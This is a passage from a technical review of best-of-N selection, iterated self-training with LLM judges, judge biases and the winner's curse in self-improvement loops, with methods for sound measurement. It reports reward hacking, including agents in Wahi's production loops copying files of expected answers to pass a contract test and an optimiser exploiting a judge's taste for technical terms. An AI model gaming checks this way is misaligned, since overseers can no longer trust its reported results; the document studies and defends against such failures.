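where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. Multiplying each answer's true quality by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality of best-of-n. For m = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both estimated their curves from a single large pool in this way, which is much less noisy than drawing a new pool for every n.

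The number of prompts limits how precisely an evaluation can locate the peak. If raising N from 16 to 64 changes whether the selected response is correct on 10% of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points, so a true decline of two points could easily go unnoticed. Since the peak is usually flat, the sensible choice is the smallest N whose quality is not clearly below the best.

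Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 answers per task, to jointly choose N, the generators and the amount of judging. Across several benchmarks, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation on new tasks, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points on at least one of them. Its forecasts do not have to be accurate in absolute terms, because an error that affects all options equally does not change which one it picks.

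A curve averaged over prompts can hide large differences between them. On a set of 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B was correct in 27% of its attempts. Ten attempts included a correct answer 61% of the time, compared with the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Many of the extra candidates in a larger pool therefore go to prompts where the judge can choose only among wrong answers. Plotting easy and hard prompts separately would show whether a larger pool helps.

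The best N also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* models a system that can decline to answer if no attempt passes its tests. Even with no penalty for drawing more samples, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. When the penalty for returning a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a correct one, the best number was zero for almost all models.

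A turning point measured for one generator and judge may not hold after either changes. In a training loop, the generator changes every round and the shifts accumulate, so even a small N can eventually take the loop past the turning point. For selection without training, a pool of 4 to 16 is reasonable if there is no outside check. In the normal model, 16 candidates provide three quarters of the gain from 64, and they are much less likely to include a rare answer that the judge badly overrates.

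## What repeated rounds do to a judge's biases

A small pool of candidates rarely contains an answer that the judge badly overrates, but repeatedly training on the winners gradually removes this protection. Each round starts from a generator that already writes what the judge prefers, so after a few rounds, picking the best of four candidates per prompt can amount to as much selection as picking once from a pool of hundreds.

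### Why rounds compound

Let F(s) be the share of the generator's answers to a prompt that score at most s. The best of N candidates scores at most s only if all N do, which has probability F(s)^N. If training reproduces the winners exactly, F^N becomes the score distribution of the next generator. Its own winners then follow (F^N)^N, or F^(N²), and after t rounds the distribution is

F^(N^t)

Running t rounds of best-of-N selection gives the same distribution of scores as a single round of best-of-N^t from the original generator, so three rounds with four candidates match one round with 64. If no two answers tie, the distribution of answers is also the same, because selection reweights each answer only by its place in the judge's ordering, and that ordering never changes.

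Sessa and colleagues give an informal version of the same identity as their reason for training BOND in stages, and the derivation confirms it. Their summarisation experiment is also consistent with it. When they trained a model to match the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers from the original model, the reward levelled off, and did so soonest for the smallest N. The reward kept rising when they instead trained repeatedly towards the best of 2 or 4 answers from a recent version of the model. At any given KL divergence, the two approaches achieved about the same reward.

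Substituting N^t into the KL formula gives t·log N − 1 + N^(−t), so the shift grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Eight rounds at N = 4 use only 32 samples per prompt but are equivalent to a pool of 65,536. That is a shift of about 10 nats, roughly what OpenAI reached with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose a large N in advance as an advantage, but developers then have to decide when to stop. In the previous section's example, the judge's blind spot makes quality peak at around 130 candidates. With that judge and N = 4, quality would peak between the third and fourth rounds, and almost all of the gain would be gone by the sixth.

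Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. A generator usually learns only part of the difference between winners and ordinary answers, which slows the compounding. Training can also strengthen some features more than selection alone would, as DPO did with convincing errors in Zhou's multi-round GSM8K experiment. If the judge changes, the exponent N^t no longer applies, because it is valid only when every round ranks answers the same way. Random errors that differ between rounds then partly cancel, but any preference the judge keeps continues to accumulate.

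### How a preference spreads

Suppose 10% of a generator's answers end with a summary, and the judge always prefers an answer with a summary to one without. The probability that none of four sampled answers has a summary is 0.9^4, or 66%, so 34% of the winners have one. If the generator learns to produce summaries at exactly the same rate as the winners in each round, the share rises to 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, after two rounds and 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%, after three.

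The table compares this with two milder cases. In the "half learned" case, half of the next generator's answers follow the winners and half follow the previous generator. In the "weak preference" case, the judge is 1.5 times as likely to choose each answer with a summary as each answer without one, and otherwise chooses at random. Given one answer of each kind, it would pick the one with the summary 60% of the time.

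| Share of answers with the trait, N = 4 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute preference, fully learned | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Absolute preference, half learned | 10% | 22% | 43% | 66% | 99.7% |
| Weak preference, fully learned | 10% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 69% |

A developer could easily miss the weak preference because it adds only three to five points per round at first. Yet the trait's share doubles in three rounds, and by the tenth most answers have it. The share grows this much because the rest of the judge's choice is random and favours no other trait for long. If the judge instead gave each answer a fixed, normally distributed score, with a bonus for summaries that produced the same 60% preference, the trait would compete with everything else the judge likes. Its share would then be about 20% after three rounds and 38% after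 ten.

The same arithmetic applies to a trait that makes answers better, which is why repeated rounds can improve a model. The judge score rises whether or not the answers get better.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Image generators are already part of such a loop. Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt, users pick one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in datasets that developers use to train new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new generator learns only from such choices. The analysis assumes that a user picks an image with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the image's reward. The weak preference in the table is the case where the trait has a reward of log 1.5.

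When the pool is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(t·r), the same as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. The number of rounds therefore determines how far the generator can move from its starting point, even without an explicit penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

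(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / max(e^r)

where K is the pool size. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the variance, so it shrinks as the outputs become more alike. In the long run, the average reaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. Only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. If many good answers shared the top reward, all of them would survive. If the judge makes even small distinctions between equally good answers, repeated selection removes most of them.

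To test this, the researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of small pictures. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "airplane", the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal over the rounds.

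Language models' answers also become less varied in such loops, as Song and colleagues found in their self-improvement experiments. This makes later corrections harder, because even a better judge cannot choose an answer that the generator no longer writes.

### Training the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used a single model as generator and judge, but its rounds of self-training included no examples of grading. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added such examples, hoping that a better judge would keep the generator from levelling off or learning to exploit the judge. Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote the answers, judged them, and compared its own judgements as a "meta-judge".

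In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged each answer's scores and trained the model with DPO on one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. To stop answers from getting longer, they used the shortest answer with a score near the top as the chosen one and the longest with a score near the bottom as the rejected one.

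For each prompt, the judge's training data came from the answer whose scores varied most. The meta-judge compared judgements of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the best and worst judgements formed another DPO pair. Only the first two rounds included this data.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. About 2.5 points of the gain came before the first round, from fine-tuning on grading examples based on human rankings. The same procedure without judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind these win rates, as in the earlier self-rewarding work.

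The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. After four rounds, the researchers had the models trained with and without judge training each pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model. GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time with judge training and 64.4% without. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, agreement was 57.4% with judge training, 53.0% without, and 56.0% for the original model. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

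The meta-judge's biases grew quickly. After the first round of training, it preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned from these verdicts to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, even though it was still grading answers from the original model. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to tell good answers apart. Wu and colleagues say that the position bias, which persisted despite their countermeasures, kept the judge from improving further in the third round.

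A judge that learns from its own verdicts is therefore in a selection loop too, and its biases can compound as the generator's can. The researchers were able to curb the bias toward long answers because they already knew about it and wrote a rule against it.

### Rewriting in a shared conversation

Repeated rounds can raise scores misleadingly even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 23 college application essays five times each. The same model, with a different prompt, scored every version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. As an outside check, the researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three annotators graded each version using the same criteria, and none saw more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

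With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell for the final rewrite. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rewrites.

These were successive rewrites of one essay, with no pool to choose from, so the experiment does not measure best-of-N, but it does help identify where the inflation came from. When GPT-3.5 judged each essay without seeing the earlier versions and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation also depended on whether the writer and the judge saw the same history. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both saw one earlier version, and diverged more when both saw three. When one saw more versions than the other, the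 gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both to misread the criteria in the same way.

Earlier scores can also affect a judge directly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their acceptance rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points.

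The presence of a previous score seemed to matter more than its size. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on a single creative text, the judge's output barely changed whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring on a low score does not explain the inflation that Pan and colleagues found, because the anchoring experiment pushed scores down while the essay judge's scores went up. Both experiments show that a judge with access to a text's history may not be grading only the text.

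Shifting every candidate's score equally doesn't change which one wins, so the danger for best-of-N is that candidates have different histories. This happens, for example, when the previous round's winner enters the new pool with its old score and the new candidates have none.

Instructions to ignore the history are unreliable. On one summarisation task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The warning worked better on a real task, checking whether marketing messages complied with rules, where a wrong earlier label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt but had no measurable effect with the warning. Developers can avoid the problem altogether, at no extra cost, by starting a new conversation for every judgement and leaving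 out earlier scores, attempt numbers and feedback.

### A judge's preference for its own text

A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself. If the current generator writes every candidate, a constant bonus for the judge's own text applies equally to all of them and does not change which one is selected. The bonus can affect the selection when the pool also contains answers from other models or from people, because only some candidates then receive it.

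A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, since a strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of similar quality from 20 models to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged pairs that contained one of its own answers, in both orders. The paper measured self-preference as how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

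Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with 42%. Seven models failed a basic test of judging ability, so their results mean little. Among the 13 that passed, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to recognise good ones predicted how neutral it was.

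These figures depend on the two grading models. If they overrate Claude's answers, for example, Claude could judge fairly and still prefer the other answer in many supposedly equal pairs, which would make it appear biased against itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also could not fully separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text by related models.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the self-preference in earlier studies to judges' uncertainty about difficult answers. When the researchers corrected for this using a baseline from comparably capable models, measured self-preference fell by an average of 99% on MATH-500. Self-preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where only 4 of 11 models showed no significant preference. The correction also changed which models looked most biased.

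Self-preference would do the most harm when the judge chooses between human and machine answers on tasks that people still do better than models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks taken from the group's work. If a judge favoured its own text on such tasks, the loop could discard the better human examples.

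One form of self-preference remains even when a single model writes all the candidates. *Who Judges Matters* cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A judge with this bias will favour the most predictable candidates in any pool. Repeated training would then work like sharpening a model with its own log-probabilities. In the earlier example, one round of sharpening turned a split of 60% to 40% between two answers into 69% to 31%. Two more rounds would make it 96% to 4%, even if the answers were equally good.

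Changing the judging format can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average. The bias fell by 70% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by much less, on average, in the other three. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes increased the bias.

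### Fresh labels and fresh starts

A judge that learns from new human ratings each round can correct preferences that the generator has begun to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human raters, compared pairs of the current generator's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter judge on these comparisons, then used PPO to train a small generator on the judge's scores.

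The judge became more reliable with each round. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it no longer collapsed at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the judge's scores never fully matched true quality. Training the new judge on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Averaging the old and new judges was not clearly better than using the newest judge alone, although combining judges helped more when they were larger.

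The best results came from discarding the trained generator after each round and restarting from the original with the improved judge. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest generator, it had often already learned to exploit an earlier judge, and average quality in the third and fourth rounds stayed below the level where the first round had begun to do damage. They conclude that such generators are hard to repair.

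The summary example shows why. Suppose three rounds have raised the share of answers with summaries from 10% to 99.9%. If a new judge neither favors nor penalizes summaries, the share stays at 99.9%. Even if the new judge always prefers answers without a summary, three more rounds at N = 4 would raise the share of such answers only from 0.1% to 7%, far below the original 90%. Starting again from the original generator restores the 90% immediately. It also prevents the rounds from compounding, because each one selects from the original distribution. However, it discards the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

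This simulation probably makes new labels look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice, because the same large model provided the labels and defined true quality, whereas human ratings contain errors and biases. People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this case and identifies preference drift and a collapse of diversity as risks. New human ratings would not reveal the drift if people's standards had shifted along with the model.

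### Mixing in original data

Adding data that the judge did not select limits how far the traits it prefers can spread, including beneficial ones. If half of each round's training data came from people whose answers contained summaries 10% of the time, the share of answers with summaries would level off at about 52% under an absolute preference for them at N = 4. If two thirds of the data came from people, the share would level off at about 33%.

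Ferbach and colleagues observed this effect with images. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the ten classes stayed about equally common, and the classifier's confidence still rose before levelling off. They also prove that if the ratio λ of selected to original data is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original data stays below −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) nats, however many rounds follow. For a pool of four, this means selected data must be less than a quarter of the total. The experiment's ratio of one half meets this condition only for pools of two, so mixing can work in practice even when the proof's condition isn't met.

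A small amount of original data may not be enough if someone manipulates the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker influenced which images the generator learned from. Adding real images moved the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not stop the attack.

### Limiting the number of rounds

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Developers who have measured how large a pool their judge can handle can keep N^t within that limit across the whole loop. A limit of 64 allows three rounds with four candidates, or six rounds with two. Developers without an outside check can use the cautious limit of 16 from the previous section, which allows only two rounds with four candidates.

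This budget is conservative if the generator learns only part of what selection favours. It can be too high with methods such as DPO, which may push a trait beyond its level in the winning answers. Developers should also track visible traits, such as length, formatting and common phrases, on a fixed set of prompts. If a trait becomes more common every round, that is a reason to stop and ask people whether it improves the answers.

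## How much of a measured gain is real

A developer who stops a loop in time still has to measure how much the model improved. The loop's own scores usually exaggerate the improvement, because keeping the version with the best score favours versions that scored well by chance, even if the test is fair. The benchmark later used to confirm the gain may also exaggerate it if it relies on a model with the same preferences as the loop's judge.

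### The winner's curse

Suppose four versions of a system each answer 70% of questions correctly, and a developer tests each one on its own random sample of 16 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points from chance alone, so the best of the four will score about 82% on average, 12 points above its true accuracy, even though the test is unbiased for each version. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

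In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop tests these on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to classify questions (TREC), classify messages to a bank (Banking77) and solve math word problems (GSM8K). A program, not a model-based judge, compared every answer with a known solution. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600 questions that were not used for selection.

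Hu and Tang treat a rewrite's measured gain as its true gain plus two errors. All the rewrites share one error because they compete against the same instruction on the same questions. The other error is specific to each rewrite. If the true gains have standard deviation s and the specific errors have standard deviation e, then the best of N rewrites leads the average one by k_N·√(s² + e²), where k_N is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. A fraction e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is luck. On fresh questions the shared error averages zero, so the expected overstatement is

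k_N · e²/√(s² + e²)

The table applies this to four rewrites with s = 7 points, a typical value in the experiments. All figures are in percentage points.

| | 16 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific error, e | 8 | 2 |
| Best rewrite's measured lead over the average rewrite | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| Its real lead | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Overstatement | 6.2 | 0.6 |

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points, the best-scoring of four rewrites will appear 3.9 points better than the current instruction when tested on 16 questions, but will actually be 2.3 points worse. With 256 questions, it will appear 0.5 points better and will actually be about as good as the current instruction.

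Such harmful rewrites were common. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and stronger models wrote only slightly better rewrites.

When most proposals are harmful, those that pass the test are disproportionately those with lucky measurement errors. For example, a rewrite that is really 8 points worse passes a test with a standard error of 8 points about 16% of the time. When it passes, it appears to be about 4 points better on average, an overstatement of 12 points.

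### Larger tests and stricter rules

Hu and Tang then ran a study with eight runs in each setting, after fixing its design and hypotheses in advance. The excess in the table is the final instruction's score on the selection questions minus its accuracy on the 600 other questions, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
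|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The larger test made the reported gains much more accurate in every setting, but it clearly improved the models only on TREC. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop reported a gain of 12.5 points when there was none.

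The loops reused the same questions in every round, so the errors accumulated. With 16 questions, the current instruction's excess, adjusted for the starting instruction's excess, grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in the second half of the runs. The formula doesn't predict this growth because it assumes fresh questions. That assumption holds for rewrites accepted in the first round, for which the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

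None of the stricter acceptance rules tested beat greedy acceptance, which keeps any rewrite that scores higher. A significance test at the 5% level mostly prevented change. With 16 questions, it accepted only one rewrite in eight runs of the 7B model on TREC, and the real gain was 12.3 points lower than with greedy acceptance. Another rule picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and required it to win on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average. A third rule set its threshold using a pilot run's data on how good rewrites usually are, and it finished 2.1 points behind. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

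Greedy acceptance may become stricter without any added rule, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score on the same questions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit this explanation, because measured gains were overstated less in later acceptances than the fresh-question model predicts, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

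The exaggeration also appears in established software. GEPA is an optimiser in which a model reads a system's failures and rewrites its prompts. With 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2 points respectively. With 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The real gains did not increase, however, perhaps because the larger validation set left budget for only about a tenth as many rewrites.

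### From known answers to judged answers

The winner's curse applies to any noisy score, including a judge's. Random variation in a judge's verdicts increases e and makes the curse worse. A judge can also have a consistent bias. Testing on 256 questions instead of 16 would remove most of the luck but would not reduce this bias.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an agent that writes reports with citations. Most of the reward came from language models that checked whether each cited source was relevant and supported the claim. The reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used for selection. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain only about 40% as large.

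Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions, but these earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, rather than to the memorised answers. The remaining gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107) persisted when a judge from another model family did the scoring. It is therefore unlikely to reflect a preference peculiar to the original judges, but it could still reflect one that many models share.

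Public leaderboards have the same problem, which matters when a developer compares an improved model with published results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, including some with model judges, they estimate that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

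### Benchmarks that share the judge's preferences

A false gain can go undetected even when a stronger model scores the answers to fresh prompts. In the training study by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that their judges imitated, scored each generator on 1,000 held-out prompts. These scores revealed the reward hacking caused by judges that scored without reasoning, but not the misleading answers that a generator learned from a reasoning judge.

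In a conventional test of the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. The 4-billion-parameter judge still produced the generator with the higher gold score, so the test would not have predicted which judge led to the better generator.

That generator scored highly because of the misleading answers, and changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target them did not help. The reasoning judges had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges trained without that reasoning led only to the ordinary pattern, in which the gold score fell. The reasoning judges probably picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and so trained the generator to exploit them.

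The false gain also carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In a variant of the experiment where the training judge compared pairs of answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts. GPT-4.1 itself scored 60.6%, and OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than the Llama and one of the best reasoning models of 2025, scored 86.8%.

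### Preference leakage

A benchmark can also favour a model whose answers aren't misleading, because that model learned its style from a model related to the benchmark's judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these "students" against each other.

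The leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of two judges' win rates for that student. It is the difference between the two, divided by the average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The final score averages this percentage over the two judges and their students.

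For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. The score only measures differences between two judges, so it would be close to zero if GPT-4o and Llama were both fair, but also if both favoured the same style.

Leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

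| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer would not detect the problem. However, a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried distinctive traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

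In the experiment closest to judge-based selection, the related model only chose the better of two answers it hadn't written, and the student trained on these choices with DPO. Leakage was just 5.2%. So one round of choosing between two answers transfers far less of a judge's style than copying its text, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect adds up over repeated rounds.

Two other papers support choosing a benchmark judge from an unrelated model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges against human labels and unrelated judges, and finds that most favour generators from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* reports that judges' preference for related models shrinks by 61% after adjusting for the probability each judge assigns to the text. Much of the family preference may therefore be a preference for familiar wording.

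### Failures in production loops

Ordinary software faults can also produce false gains. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes eleven failures from several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract analysis, compliance checks and code review.

In the most blatant example, agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1% without file access. The perfect score exposed the cheating because one faulty case required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no agent honestly analysing the contract would do. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

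Another optimiser found a bias in the judge towards certain technical terms and made the agent begin every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Two failures came from software faults rather than a judge's preferences. In one, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder, and the program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it silently recorded each one as 3 out of 5. Because human ratings clustered near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. In the other, an import bug marked some contract violations as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match the wrong labels.

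Wahi also tuned a code-quality judge's prompt on 15 software directories until the judge matched human ratings 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the ratings across all 54 directories. Overfitting is a natural explanation, but a model rated the other 39 directories, so the change of rater may explain part of the drop.

These are field observations, mostly from single runs on fewer than 20 cases and with one model family, so they give little indication of how common each failure is. Even Wahi's best evidence of a real gain is weak. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones.

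### Designing a sound measurement

The simplest safeguard against the winner's curse is a set of questions that the loop never uses. Hu and Tang tested the starting instruction and a late one on such questions and compared the measured gain with the gain on 300 others. For loops that selected on 16 questions, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

| Source of the estimate | Extra evaluations | Typical error |
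|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 0 | 15.5 points |
| 16 fresh questions | 32 | 10.7 points |
| 64 fresh questions | 128 | 5.7 points |
| 128 fresh questions | 256 | 4.4 points |

The loop's reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and testing on fresh questions removed this bias. A check with 64 questions used a tenth of the resources of the loop's own testing. However, its error of about 6 points was nearly as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points, so a check of that size can expose a false gain of 20 points but cannot confirm a real gain of 5.

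A suitable number of questions can be chosen from the standard error of the gain, which is √(v/m) for m questions, where v is the per-question variance of the difference between the two versions' results. When answers are either right or wrong and the gain is small, v is roughly the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. At v = 0.2, 64 questions give a standard error of 5.6 points, and 500 questions reduce it to 2 points. Both versions should answer the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel.

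The test questions stay held out only if nobody acts on the results. If a developer tests every round on them and keeps the best-scoring round, they become another selection set. They should also cover different topics from the selection questions, as in the work by Lumer and colleagues, because near-duplicates would reward memorisation.

Even on fresh questions, scores from the loop's own judge still measure that judge's preferences. At least one check should therefore work without a judge model, as Zhou's hidden exact-match check does. If a program cannot check the answers, people can rate a random sample of them without knowing which version produced each one.

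Human ratings can also correct a judge's estimate on a larger set. A judge that overrates old and new answers equally still measures the gain correctly, so what matters is the change in its error:

true gain = judged gain − (overrating of new answers − overrating of old answers)

Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 20 points, but on a sample that people also rated, the judge overrates the old answers by 5 points and the new ones by 17. The corrected gain is 20 − (17 − 5) = 8 points. The sample must include answers from the final model, because training may have produced errors that the old answers did not contain. Li and colleagues tested a related correction for preference leakage, a judge's bias towards related models. Adjusting the judge with a separate set of human-labelled answers reduced this bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, whereas warning the judge did not help.

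A benchmark judge from outside the loop is useful, but it should be unrelated to the generator, the selecting judge and any model that wrote training data. Agreement between the two judges is still weak evidence of a real gain, because judges from different families share many errors. Reading some of the highest-scoring answers takes little effort and catches failures that every judge misses, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

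Finally, testing one trained model provides little evidence about the method that produced it. In Hu and Tang's eight runs of the smaller model on TREC, all with 16 selection questions and otherwise identical settings, the real gains had a standard deviation of about 8 points. More test questions would not reduce that variation. Evaluating the method requires several complete runs and an uncertainty estimate that reflects the differences between them.
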